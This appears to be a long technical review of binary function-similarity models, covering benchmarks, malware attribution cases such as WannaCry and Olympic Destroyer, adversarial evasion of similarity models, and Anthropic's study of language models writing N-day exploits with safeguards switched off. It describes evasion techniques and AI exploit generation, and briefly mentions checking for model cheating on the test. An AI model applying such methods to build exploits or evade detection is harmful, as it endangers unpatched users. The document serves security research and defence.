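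| Model | Standard: everything mixed | Firmware: optimization level | Malware: compiler | Obfuscated | Independently written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HermesSim | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Zeek | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Trex | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini with learned block descriptions | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
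| SAFE | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| FunctionSimSearch | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| FCatalog | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The ranking results are less reassuring than most of these figures. On the standard set with everything mixed, Zeek had an AUC of 0.91 but ranked the true match first for only 27% of queries. FCatalog did so for 30%, with an AUC of 0.66. A raw-byte hash like FCatalog's ranks the match first when the two builds are similar but does no better than chance when they are for different processors, so its AUC over all pairs is low even though a fair share of its searches succeed.

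HermesSim's recall@1, the share of queries for which it ranked the true match first, also fell. It was 91% with everything mixed, but 61% when the processor family stayed the same and the compiler, optimization level and number of bits varied. The AUC in that second test was still 0.96. The mixed test was easier, presumably because many of its randomly drawn pairs share a compiler.

A more basic limit is that Fan and colleagues retrained every model except Trex on part of each dataset before testing it on the rest. The malware column therefore measures how well those designs perform on malware after training on malware. REFuSe-Bench comes closer to testing what happens when an analyst downloads a finished model and applies it to a new kind of program.

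### The firmware and malware sets

Fan and colleagues report the drop on firmware as 10–20% in their introduction and as 0.05 to 0.10 in their discussion of results. These figures can be checked against their AUC table, which has results for two of the tests on both the standard and the firmware set. The nine models' average AUC was lower on firmware by 0.06 when only the compiler version differed and by 0.12 when the optimization level differed.

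These averages are not typical of any group of models. In the optimization test, four models (Trex, Zeek, Asm2Vec and FunctionSimSearch) lost between 0.18 and 0.20, and the other five lost 0.10 or less. HermesSim lost only 0.01. FCatalog lost 0.04 and scored 0.90, second to HermesSim. This agrees with REFuSe-Bench, where raw bytes also gave good results on closely related builds.

The firmware also differs from the router software in BinAres. It consists of chip makers' sample programs for controlling small wireless chips and sensors. The team compiled programs from three chip makers with 15 versions of the ARM compiler, at six optimization levels. All the programs target the same processor family, so the set doesn't test whether someone with a PC copy of an OpenSSL function could find it in software for another processor.

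The paper describes its malware in two incompatible ways. According to the data section, the team took the source code of Linux malware, such as versions of the Mirai botnet, from two public archives and compiled it with nine compiler versions at five optimization levels. According to the results section, the same files were "collected from the wild" and not systematically recompiled. The first description must be right, because the tests vary one compiler setting at a time, which requires knowing the settings, and the team identifies matches by function names, which malware authors normally strip from their binaries. Nine compilers at five levels would also produce 45 builds per project, close to the 48 binaries per project that the paper counts.

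The malware set was easy because compiling published source code produces ordinary, unobfuscated programs. The team had expected it to be hard because malware is often obfuscated. When only the compiler version changed, eight of the nine models had an AUC of at least 0.97, and the ninth had 0.91. Fan and colleagues concede that the set hardly separates the models. It also can't show how well they handle packed or disguised samples, and MOTIF remains the better test of real malware despite its coarse labels.

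The processing times need the same caution. The paper gives HermesSim 326 seconds per hundred functions on malware, but under 3 seconds on the standard set. Its network ran for 3,511 seconds on 1,438 malware functions and for 4,765 seconds on 309,524 standard ones. Since the running time barely depends on the number of functions, it must come mostly from something else, perhaps the number of test pairs or a fixed start-up cost. The time per function is therefore a poor guide to how long a large search would take.

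### Obfuscated programs

For the obfuscated set, Fan and colleagues applied three publicly available obfuscators to ordinary open-source programs. The changes included replacing simple instructions with longer equivalents, adding branches that never run, and rearranging a function's control flow. The team chose changes that keep each function separate so that the correct matches stay clear.

HermesSim scored perfectly on every measure, including recall@1, for all three obfuscators. Its graph leaves out much of what these tools alter. But the training set contained examples from the same obfuscators, so the result shows that the design can learn to match functions despite changes it has seen in training. The model would have no such examples from a newly written obfuscator.

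The spread in the other models' scores depends heavily on the obfuscator. Almost every model reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on programs from one of the three obfuscators, and nearly all of the errors were on programs from the other two.

The rank scores for this set also look odd, because SAFE, Zeek and Trex each have a recall@1 equal to their MRR@10 (0.46 for SAFE). If these figures are right, the true match almost never ranked second to tenth when one of these models failed to rank it first. One model might behave like that, but the same pattern in three makes an error in the figures more likely. The AUC values don't have this problem.

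### Code that different people wrote

The hardest set comes from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site where many people solve the same problem. Fan and colleagues collected C programs from 16 weekly contests and kept those that had passed the site's tests and used no helper functions. Two solutions to the same problem count as a match. SAFE scored highest on this set with 0.86, followed by Gemini with 0.83 and Trex with 0.82, while HermesSim fell to 0.70, level with FCatalog.

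The team traced the failure to pairs of programs that solve the same problem in different ways. In one problem, a railway line has numbered stations, and the program has to decide whether a train from X to Y stops at Z. Most contestants checked whether Z lies between X and Y, but one moved the train along the line one station at a time and noted whether it reached Z. That solution was part of all five matching pairs that HermesSim scored lowest. It has a loop where the other solutions have a few comparisons, so their graphs have little in common.

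Flake's function shows a similar contrast, with a loop in one form and a single addition in the other. But the compiler makes that change, and it is more predictable than contestants are. It makes the same kind of change in thousands of other functions, so a model can learn the pattern from training pairs.

Fan and colleagues credit Trex's better result to its recorded runs of code, which capture what a function does regardless of how it is written. This explanation is fairly weak because, according to Marcelli and colleagues, Trex uses such runs only during its first training phase and compares functions from their instructions alone. SAFE and Gemini also had a higher AUC than Trex without running any code. Fan and colleagues also give two different figures for Trex, 0.82 in their main table and 0.69 in a later discussion.

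All the models ranked matches poorly. The text reports a recall@1 of 0.34 for Trex, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.30 for SAFE, with MRR@10 values of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.28. Some of these figures must be wrong, because the MRR can't be lower than recall@1. A correct match ranked first adds one point to both measures, while one ranked lower adds only to the MRR. The team may have swapped the two sets of figures. Either way, the best models put a solution to the same problem first only about a third of the time, so the analyst still has to do most of the work.

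This matters less to someone looking for old copies of an OpenSSL function, who wants code from the same source. A tool that also returned all independently written code for the same job would make the list of results longer, and in the BinAres study such lookalikes almost never shared the query's flaw. HermesSim scores low here on a task its developers didn't design it for. But an analyst who suspects that a malware author has rewritten a known tool from scratch does need a model that recognises code that does the same job, and none of the nine is reliable for that.

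Neither benchmark compares its top model with the other's, because Saul and colleagues did not test HermesSim and Fan and colleagues did not test REFuSe. EXHIB also has no data on Windows programs or real malware samples, where REFuSe did best.

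## From shared code to a culprit: WannaCry, Olympic Destroyer and malware families

An analyst who finds a familiar function in new malware usually wants to know who is behind it. To find out, the analyst has to establish that the two functions match, that the two programs belong to one malware family, and that the same people made or used both. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, nor the third from the second.

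Two functions count as a match only if only common source code would explain their similarity. Very short functions often look alike by chance, and a model sometimes gives two unrelated functions nearly the same embedding.

*MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) defines a malware family as a collection of malicious files that derive from common source code. Two programs from different families can still contain matching functions because they use the same public library or were built with the same compiler, which adds its own code. Packers cause a similar problem by wrapping a program in a layer that hides its real code. An analyst who sees only this layer finds the same code in unrelated programs. Linking programs to the same family therefore requires shared code that unrelated programs lack.

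Linking a family to a group of people also requires that nobody else had the code. That condition fails when source code leaks, as the Mirai botnet's did, or when criminals sell it. Malware authors also copy from published tools and from one another, and some plant traces of another group.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after finding the code = odds before × P(shared code | same group) / P(shared code | different groups)

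Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 50 that two programs come from the same group. If programs from one group share a function like this half the time, and programs from different groups share it once in a thousand pairs, the ratio of those rates is 500 and the odds rise to 10 to 1. If the function comes from a public tool that turns up in one unrelated pair in ten, the ratio is 5 and the odds rise only to 1 to 10. A similarity model shows only that the two programs share code, so the analyst needs other evidence of who else has it.

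### Family names from threat reports

Testing a family classifier requires files whose family is already known, and labelling them takes experts a long time. Joyce and colleagues cite an average of ten hours for one person to fully analyse an unfamiliar malware file. For the MOTIF dataset, they collected labels that experts had already published. They went through thousands of reports released between January 2016 and January 2021 by 14 organisations, including several antivirus companies and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They kept only reports that were free to read, analysed the malware in technical detail, and listed file hashes with a clear family for each. The 644 remaining reports covered 4,369 files, of which the team obtained 3,095 Windows files from 454 families.

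The labels depend partly on convention. Joyce and colleagues did not count legitimate tools that attackers abuse, such as Cobalt Strike, as families, and they did not assign a program that only downloads or launches malware to that malware's family. Security companies also give the same family different names. The 454 families have 968 aliases, including 15 for WannaCry. When a family reappeared under a new name, the team recorded the name as an alias if the program did nothing new, and treated the program as a separate variant if it had gained significant functions.

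The collection also over-represents malware that security companies chose to write about. Analysts had already linked 974 of the files, nearly a third, to 42 groups or campaigns known for targeted attacks.

Most malware datasets take their labels from antivirus products instead. To check how reliable those labels are, the team submitted all the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus products at once. AVClass, a widely used tool that tidies up the products' names and picks the most common one, named the right family for 46.8% of the files, or 50.6% with MOTIF's list of aliases. A majority vote among the products was right for 1,178 files and wrong for 719, and no name won a majority for the other 1,198. The team's accuracy figure of 62.1% leaves out the files without a majority. Counting them as failures lowers it to 38%. For 577 files, no product gave the right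 name, so no way of combining the products' answers could have found it.

Earlier tests did not reveal this weakness. AVClass had F1 scores above 0.9 on two older collections, Drebin and Malheur, but researchers had labelled both by a vote among antivirus products, so the tests largely compared those products with themselves. The scores also measure only whether a tool groups related files together, not whether it names the group correctly. By that measure AVClass had a precision of 76% and a recall of 67% on MOTIF, even though it gave the wrong name more often than the right one.

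### Assigning families with learned models

A sound test of family assignment would train a model on samples from before a certain date, then have it assign each later file to one family or mark it as belonging to a new one. The published tests on MOTIF don't do this.

Saul and colleagues came closest to testing learned function embeddings on assigning malware to families. In their REFuSe-Bench trial, 62% of nearest matches came from the correct family, out of 454. But they scored each function separately and did not combine the results to assign whole files to families. They also counted library functions, which reveal nothing about the family. MOTIF has only one file for 131 of the families, so a correct match for those could only come from the query's own file. The team did not separate the files by date either, so a query could match a sample that appeared years later.

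Joyce and colleagues did predict one family per file, but from measurements of the whole file instead of function embeddings. They excluded the 131 families with only one file, leaving 2,964 files from 323 families. They trained on four fifths of these files and tested on the rest, repeating this five times. A model built from decision trees was right for 72.4% of files, and a neural network given the raw bytes was right for 48.7%. Always guessing the largest family, the IcedID banking trojan, would be right for 4.8%. The split between training and test files ignored dates here too.

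New families were a greater problem. The team mixed the 131 files from single-file families with 297 files from known ones and tried three methods for spotting the outliers, one of which flagged nothing. Judging by the published precision and recall, the method that found the most new-family files flagged 215 files, of which 50 (23%) were from new families. Flagging files at random would give about 31%. Neither experiment is a sound guide to how often a model would correctly identify the family of next month's malware.

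### WannaCry: one shared function

WannaCry is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 300,000 computers, according to Fortune's *Researchers Think the WannaCry Ransomware Attack Is Similar* (2017). On 15 May Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, posted a cryptic tweet pointing to two malware samples that shared some code. One was an early version of WannaCry from February 2017, and the other was a program from February 2015 that gave attackers remote access to a computer (a backdoor). The security company Kaspersky traced the backdoor to the Lazarus Group, which it held responsible for the destructive attack on Sony and the Bangladesh bank heist. Some researchers had identified Lazarus as a North Korean operation.

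In *WannaCry*, Suiche confirmed the match and identified the older sample as Contopee, a family that Symantec had linked to Lazarus a year earlier. The case against Lazarus therefore depended on Symantec having been right about Contopee, and on the same people having written both the February version of WannaCry and the one that spread in May. Kaspersky thought they had, because the two versions had almost the same list of file types to encrypt, but it allowed that someone else with access to the source code could have built the later one.

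Somebody could also have copied the function from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators. Kaspersky considered this possible but unlikely, noting that the function was missing from later versions of WannaCry. An imposter would presumably have left it in the version investigators were sure to examine.

The function was less distinctive than the headlines suggested. Plohmann (2017), in *Quick analysis write-up on the link between Lazarus and WannaCry*, ran it in a debugger a day after Mehta's message and found that it builds the opening message of an encrypted internet connection. Plohmann agreed that both copies very likely came from the same source code and that their authors had used similar compilers, but wrote that "the exclusivity of the code defines the strength of the link". Many programs open encrypted connections, and if the source turned out to be public, the match could be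 a coincidence.

In December 2017, seven months after the WannaCry outbreak, the US and British governments publicly blamed North Korea, relying on more evidence than the shared function.

### Searching a whole malware collection

Mehta's find would be easier to repeat now with the free tool described in *MCRIT* (Plohmann, 2023). The MinHash-based Code Relationship & Investigation Toolkit compares one program with thousands of others, while BinDiff compares only two at a time. MCRIT doesn't use a learned model. It uses MinHash, a way of estimating how much two sets overlap.

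For code, the set might contain all the short runs of instructions in a function. The program applies a hash function to every item in the set and keeps only the smallest result, then does the same with many other hash functions. The list of smallest results is the set's signature. If two sets share a fraction J of all the items found in either one, any given hash function produces the same smallest result for both with probability J, so the share of positions where their signatures agree is an estimate of J. If two functions have 30 items in common, out of 40 found in either, their signatures would agree in about three quarters of the positions. Like embeddings, signatures need to be computed only once.

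Plohmann tried MCRIT on the February 2017 version of WannaCry, using a collection of about 7,000 samples with eight million functions. The search took about 15 seconds on an eight-core machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. It returned 64,000 matches for 177 of the program's 450 functions. Other WannaCry samples matched best, followed by some known Lazarus families. Plohmann then hid every function found in many other families, and the one Mehta had pointed out was among the few left.

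That filter is a practical way to check whether shared code is exclusive to a few families. A function found in hundreds of families is probably library code, while one found in only two deserves a closer look. MCRIT can also remove library functions directly if its database holds labelled copies of them. *Upgraded MCRIT Feature* (Plohmann, 2023) describes the first of these reference sets, which included the compression library zlib, and a plan to add the code that Microsoft's compiler inserts.

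By August 2023 Plohmann's demonstration server held all of Malpedia, a malware collection organised by family, which Plohmann had worked on since 2016. The collection had 7,369 samples from 1,737 families, with about 9.2 million functions. An analyst can also search for single blocks, using an exact fingerprint that ignores memory addresses. Of the collection's 39.2 million blocks, 8.5 million were distinct, so each distinct block occurred between four and five times on average. Looking up every block of the WannaCry function took 1.1 seconds. One of those blocks, which uses random numbers in an odd way, appeared in both Contopee and WannaCry.

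Such a search can only show that code is rare within the collection. A function found in two of Malpedia's families might also be in public code that nobody has loaded into the database, a concern Plohmann raised in 2017. Joyce and colleagues note that some of Malpedia's family labels came from automated methods, including similarity to known samples, so a new match can partly repeat the comparison that produced the label.

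Embedding models could extend the search to malware families rebuilt with other compilers or for other processors, which hash matching tends to miss. They would also return more false matches, and a few of those could make a rare function look common or link two families that share no code.

### Olympic Destroyer: evidence against the wrong group

On 9 February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* cites media reports that display monitors and Wi-Fi shut down and that visitors could not print tickets because the website was offline. Researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer and began comparing its code with malware they had already collected.

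Code comparisons linked Olympic Destroyer to malware from more than one group. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, published on 14 February, reports small overlaps with several Lazarus families. It also cites the security company Intezer, which had found code fragments shared with three groups that researchers associate with China. Recorded Future warned that, with a low enough similarity threshold, the malware could seem to come from North Korea, China or Russia.

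Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reviewed the candidates later that month. According to Intezer, Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, one of the groups associated with China. But that tool was based on Mimikatz, an open-source program, and NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017, also used code derived from Mimikatz. A function for generating encryption keys looked like better evidence because Intezer had seen it only in malware from APT10, another of the three groups, but this shows only that the function was rare in Intezer's collection.

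The main evidence for Lazarus was the component that destroys files. Like a Lazarus program used in the bank heists, it overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. The code was not identical, and Talos noted that the earlier program's method was public, so somebody could have imitated it. The malware also contained unused data structures from a published exploit. Talos thought these were probably a trap for analysts, but they could also have been left over from an unfinished feature.

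The strongest trace of Lazarus was outside the functions, in the Rich header, a record that Microsoft's tools add to most programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many items each one produced. Kaspersky found that the Rich header in the file-destroying component was identical to one in known Lazarus malware and matched no other file in its collection, clean or malicious. Such a match is normally a good clue. Joyce and colleagues tested a hash built partly from the Rich header on MOTIF, and the groups it formed had a precision of at least 96%.

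Kaspersky then compared the record with the rest of the program. The record described a small program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist at that time, and its startup code came from the 2010 version of the toolkit. When the team rebuilt a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, the new program had a completely different record. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had copied the original record from a Lazarus sample. Another version of the malicious program, apparently built in a hurry after the attack had begun, had a record that looked genuine.

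Kaspersky's accounts differ on how convinced it had been that Lazarus was responsible. According to its press release, the company had preliminarily concluded that it was, then reconsidered after investigating at a site in South Korea. The detailed analysis presents the match as suspicious from the start.

In October 2020 the UK government attributed the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said its hackers had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced an indictment over a series of attacks, including the one on the Games. Moscow has repeatedly denied such allegations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

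A better similarity model would not have prevented the confusion. Olympic Destroyer contained Mimikatz code, so even a perfect model would have found the same match with APT3's tool. The mistake was treating a public tool as evidence of a particular group. A function search also would not have exposed the forged record, because the record isn't part of any function. Kaspersky caught the forgery by checking whether the record was consistent with the other evidence.

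### Deliberate changes that mislead the models

The people behind Olympic Destroyer forged a record that analysts check. Researchers have since tested whether changes to the code itself can mislead a learned model without altering what the program does. An attacker might want to make a function look different from its original, so that a search misses it, or similar to a chosen function, so that it passes as harmless.

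Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, tried to hide functions and to disguise them as other functions on Gemini, the graph matching network (GMN) and SAFE. They took 500 functions from six open-source projects, such as curl and OpenSSL, and used automated searches to add instructions that never run. Hiding a function succeeded if its similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.5 or less, and disguising it succeeded if its similarity to the chosen function reached 0.8. The table gives the success rate of the best attack on each model.

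| Model | Looks unlike its original | Looks like a chosen function |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53.9% | 36.6% |
| GMN | 93.8% | 59.7% |
| SAFE | 90.6% | 83.4% |

Hiding a function was easier against every model and took far fewer added instructions. Gemini was the most resistant, probably because it reduces each block to a few counts, which also makes it less accurate than the newer models.

The team measured scores for pairs of functions, but an analyst sees a ranked list. In the team's tests, pairs of unrelated functions scored 0.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 22% of unrelated functions score above 0.5, so in a pool of 10,000 the altered function, with a score of 0.5, would rank behind about 2,200 wrong ones. An unaltered match with the typical score of 0.79 would rank behind about 70.

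Keeping a model's design secret may not help much. An attacker who could only submit functions and see the scores did about as well overall as one with full access to the model's internals. An attacker with full access can see which changes to the model's numerical input would work best, but real instructions can't produce most of them. However, this result assumes unlimited queries, which a company running its own private search would not offer to outsiders.

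They repeated the experiment on 63 functions from the leaked Mirai source code. Hiding a function took about five added instructions on average, and disguising one as a harmless function took about 30. They did not try to conceal that the added code never runs, so a defender could remove it before comparing functions.

In *Fool Me If You Can* (February 2026), Kim and colleagues tested six models on a wider range of changes: Genius, Gemini, Asm2Vec, SAFE, Trex and BinShot, a transformer that takes instructions as text. They applied eight kinds of change to 620 Linux programs, producing 9,565 variants. Some changes rearrange or rewrite existing code, while others add instructions with no effect or restructure the control flow. Two thirds of the original programs came from a single package of basic system tools, and none was malware.

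No model withstood every kind of change, and each did worst when the change affected the input it relied on. Reordering the blocks of a function cut BinShot's recall, here the share of matching pairs that a model recognises, from 97% to 4%, while the other five models lost less than seven percentage points. Restructuring the control flow lowered Genius's recall from 95% to 28% and Gemini's from 91% to 29%, since both rely on the control-flow graph, but BinShot lost comparatively little. Trex and Asm2Vec did best on small rewrites within the code, losing less than nine percentage points each.

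Uhm and colleagues also altered functions so that BinShot would mistake them for one of ten chosen functions. With the smallest permitted addition, this worked about 79% of the time on average, and the 98.3% they highlight is for the easiest of the ten. The average rose to nearly 100% when they allowed longer additions. When they tested the same altered functions on other models, the attack succeeded on average about 14% of the time against Trex, which is also a transformer, about 10% against Asm2Vec, and 3% to 4% against the others. The models would presumably have made some of those mistakes with unaltered functions too. An attacker who doesn't know which model a defender uses would therefore usually fail, although Uhm and colleagues call the transfer to Trex strong.

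Both studies are limited as evidence about real attacks. Capozzi and colleagues mostly simulated the added instructions in the model's input instead of rebuilding the program, after checking that this gave comparable scores. Uhm and colleagues did not prove that every variant still works like the original. Neither team tested CLAP, HermesSim or DeJina, the most accurate tools in the BinAtlas comparison.

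Both teams suggest defences but tested none. Capozzi and colleagues propose discarding a random share of the instructions before the comparison, designing inputs that are harder to manipulate, or training a separate model to recognise altered functions. Uhm and colleagues suggest adding altered code to the training data and combining the code with records of what the program does when it runs. HermesSim's perfect scores on EXHIB's obfuscated programs are some evidence that training on altered code helps, but those scores cover only changes the model had already seen.

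An analyst who reads the top results would notice that a disguised function does a different job from its supposed match, but wouldn't see a hidden function, because it never reaches the top of the list. Hidden functions are therefore the greater danger when an analyst reads the results, while disguised ones matter more when software acts on the scores automatically.

### Rebuilding malware from its machine code

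Analysts who attribute malware to a group usually assume that outsiders can't easily obtain the group's source code. In November 2026 Intezer showed that AI agents can reconstruct a close equivalent. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the company rebuilt two commercial programs and a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Talos attributes to the Turla group. Intezer rated the backdoor the hardest of the three. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work, with support from another AI model, Kimi K3.

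The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, which compiled into a program with 1,072 functions. The original had 1,041, of which BinDiff matched 1,034, and BinDiff rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Because BinDiff mostly compares structure, Intezer called this "a statement about shape" and checked behaviour separately by comparing each rebuilt function with its original in a readable translation of the machine code.

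The rebuild gives defenders source code to read and search instead of machine code. But it also weakens an assumption used in attribution, that similar programs come from the same group. An analyst who found a new program 92.8% similar to a Turla backdoor would normally put it in the same family and suspect the same people. A group with only a captured sample might now be able to produce such a program, and nearly all of its functions would match instead of one. Attackers have used other groups' malware to mislead investigators before. According to Recorded Future, Turla did so by placing unrelated malware on its victims' machines.

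Intezer did not publish how long the rebuild took or what it cost, so it is hard to say how many groups could do the same. Intezer recommends that software companies obfuscate their programs to make them harder to reconstruct. Malware authors can also use obfuscation, which would make their code harder for defenders to read and for rivals to copy.

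## Anthropic's N-day experiment and the evidence on attackers

The attackers in the previous section tried to mislead similarity models or the analysts who use them. Attackers can also run such tools themselves. The worry that function search helps attackers more than defenders rests on three claims:

1. Attackers gain from locating functions with a known flaw.
2. Similarity tools make locating them much cheaper.
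3. Defenders do not gain as much, or as fast.

If all three claims are true, each improvement in function search shifts the advantage towards attackers, and researchers have a reason to hold back their best models. Each claim needs its own evidence, because finding a flawed function may be very valuable to an attacker who can already find it easily without a learned model.

The claims also cover two kinds of search. In patch diffing, an attacker compares a program before and after a security update to learn which flaw the update fixed. In a search for copies, the attacker already knows the flaw and looks for other products that contain the same function. Researchers designed the embedding models mainly to find copies, but the best-documented cases of AI turning known flaws into attacks involve patch diffing.

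### Patch diffing

Anyone who has the versions of a program from before and after a security update can compare them and look for the flaw in the functions that changed. An analyst reads those functions, works out what mistake the developers corrected, and writes an exploit, a program or input that uses the mistake to make the software do something it shouldn't. The exploit then works on any machine that hasn't installed the update.

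Matching functions is much easier here than in a search of unrelated firmware, because the vendor normally builds both versions with the same compiler and settings. Judging the differences is harder because an update may bundle several fixes with new features, and the compiler may alter code that the fix didn't change, as it did in the curl function that Liu and colleagues examined.

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of the remaining work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Many security fixes add a check that rejects dangerous input, so an input that fails the new check will often trigger the flaw in the old version. Their system found such inputs for five Microsoft programs, using updates from Windows Update. They counted any input that triggered the flaw as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program, which is a lower bar than taking control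 of a computer. They also warned that when a vendor delivers an update gradually, attackers who receive it early can attack everyone who is still waiting.

For most flaws, an expert still had to write the exploit by hand. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, gives examples of how long this took. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, appeared after about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The study also cites WannaCry, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. WannaCry is a poor example because its creators took their exploit from leaked hacking tools, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, rather than working it out from the update.

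The danger of a faster exploit depends on the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation on devices. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly quick patching. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's computers, and it forces a restart on day 11. A computer on this schedule is patched in time if attackers need a month to build an exploit, but it may be exposed for ten days if they need only a day.

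At the other extreme, router manufacturers that replaced an outdated library in their firmware took 1.34 years on average, or about 489 days, according to Chen and colleagues. If attackers needed a day instead of a month to build an exploit, these devices would be exposed to it for 488 days instead of 459, an increase of only 6%. Lower cost probably matters more than speed for such devices, because it justifies exploiting flaws that nobody would previously have spent weeks on.

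### Anthropic's test on Windows

Xiao and colleagues tested how much of the work language models can now do. They picked 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026, after the training cutoff of every model tested. Each flaw lets someone with limited rights on a computer gain full control of it. The team chose this type because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

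For each flaw, the model received what an attacker could obtain on the day of the update: the old and new binaries, decompiled code for the old one, Microsoft's short public notice, and a function-by-function comparison of the two versions. It also had Microsoft's public debug symbols, which link addresses in the code to function names. It could test its ideas on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the vulnerable version of Windows. Each model made three attempts per flaw.

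In the first stage of the test, the model had to trigger the flaw, which crashed the machine. In the second, it had to use the flaw to gain full control. The team rebuilt each submission and ran it again on a fresh virtual machine, and a language model checked that the result came from the intended flaw and not from cheating on the test.

Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, triggered 18 of the 21 flaws. Opus 4.8 triggered 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each. The team tested these three public models with their safeguards switched off. Only Mythos Preview gained full control, for eight flaws. Opus 4.8 built several of the necessary parts but could not combine them.

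Triggering the 18 flaws took Mythos Preview up to six hours and cost about $2,200 in usage fees. The eight complete exploits cost $15,700, or just under $2,000 each, and were all ready within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*.

The results don't fully support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's updates into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview needed longer than an afternoon and never gained full control with 13 of the 21 flaws. The team also timed each flaw separately and used the fastest of three attempts, so matching these times would mean running dozens of attempts at once. They didn't test anyone without expertise. Security researchers chose the flaws, prepared the files and built the test machines, which they set to crash as soon as a memory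 error occurred, making it easier to see whether an attempt had worked.

These flaws are also useful only to someone who can already run a program on the victim's computer. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign takes time and money to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They argue that writing the exploit was the step most limited by scarce expertise.

They also cast doubt on Microsoft's ratings, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. However, a crash is not the kind of exploitation the ratings are meant to predict. The one complete exploit the team reports for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely" is stronger evidence against the ratings.

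### What the function comparison contributed

Ghidriff, a free tool that works with Ghidra and uses conventional matching, compared the old and new Windows files. Every model received its output, and the team reports no runs without it. The experiment therefore can't show how much function matching contributed to the eight exploits, and it didn't test learned embeddings.

The experiment gives some indirect evidence about whether better matching would help attackers. In the Windows results, all four models had the same comparison, yet one produced eight complete exploits and the other three produced none. The models differed in their ability to build an exploit once they knew where to look. Better matching would not obviously have helped the weaker ones, since they had already triggered 13 to 15 of the flaws.

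Matching was also unusually easy. The symbols included function names for both versions, so a program could pair most functions by name, and the two versions came from the same company only weeks apart. Preparing the Ghidra and Ghidriff files for the whole set took about two hours, before timing began. Even an instant matching tool would have saved an attacker no more than those two hours.

The comparison may still have mattered. The Windows kernel has very many functions, and without a list of the changed ones a model would have had to find them itself. But the model had both binaries and a set of standard analysis tools, so it might have made its own comparison, at some cost in time and money. A direct test would run the same models without a comparison, with a conventional one, and with one from a learned model.

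That would still measure only patch diffing. To test the search for copies, researchers would have to give the models a known flaw and a collection of firmware built for other processors with unknown settings, then compare how many working exploits the models produced with and without an embedding search. Anthropic's study did not run such a test, so it only weakly supports the claim that similarity tools make attacks much cheaper.

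### The same test with source code

In a companion experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed function matching. They took 18 security fixes for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript in web pages. Because Firefox is open source, the models received the changed lines of source code, along with vulnerable and fixed builds for testing.

Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and exploited two. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each exploited one, and the other two of the six models exploited none. Models had improved quickly at triggering flaws, the easier stage. Opus 4.5, the oldest model for which the team reports a result, had triggered only two.

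Mythos Preview wrote complete exploits for 44% of the flaws with source code and 38% without it. This small difference is only a rough sign that missing source code is no longer a serious obstacle, because the flaws and the definitions of success also differed. Opus 4.8 wrote two exploits with source code and none without it. Machine code may still slow weaker models, but two exploits are too few to show it.

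A second round measured reliability by giving the three best models 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws on every attempt, while the other two models each did so for only one. An attacker with an unreliable model has to pay for many failed attempts.

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, adds fixes to its public source code before it ships them to users, which creates a delay before the patch gap begins. For the fixes in the test, the median delay was 19 days. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour, so an attacker who followed the public code could in principle have had an exploit more than two weeks before any user could install the fix. The exploits ran against SpiderMonkey alone, not the complete browser, so attacking a real user would take further work.

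### What attackers have done with AI

The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes three relevant cases. The group tracks hackers for Google and can see some of the requests they send to Google's Gemini models.

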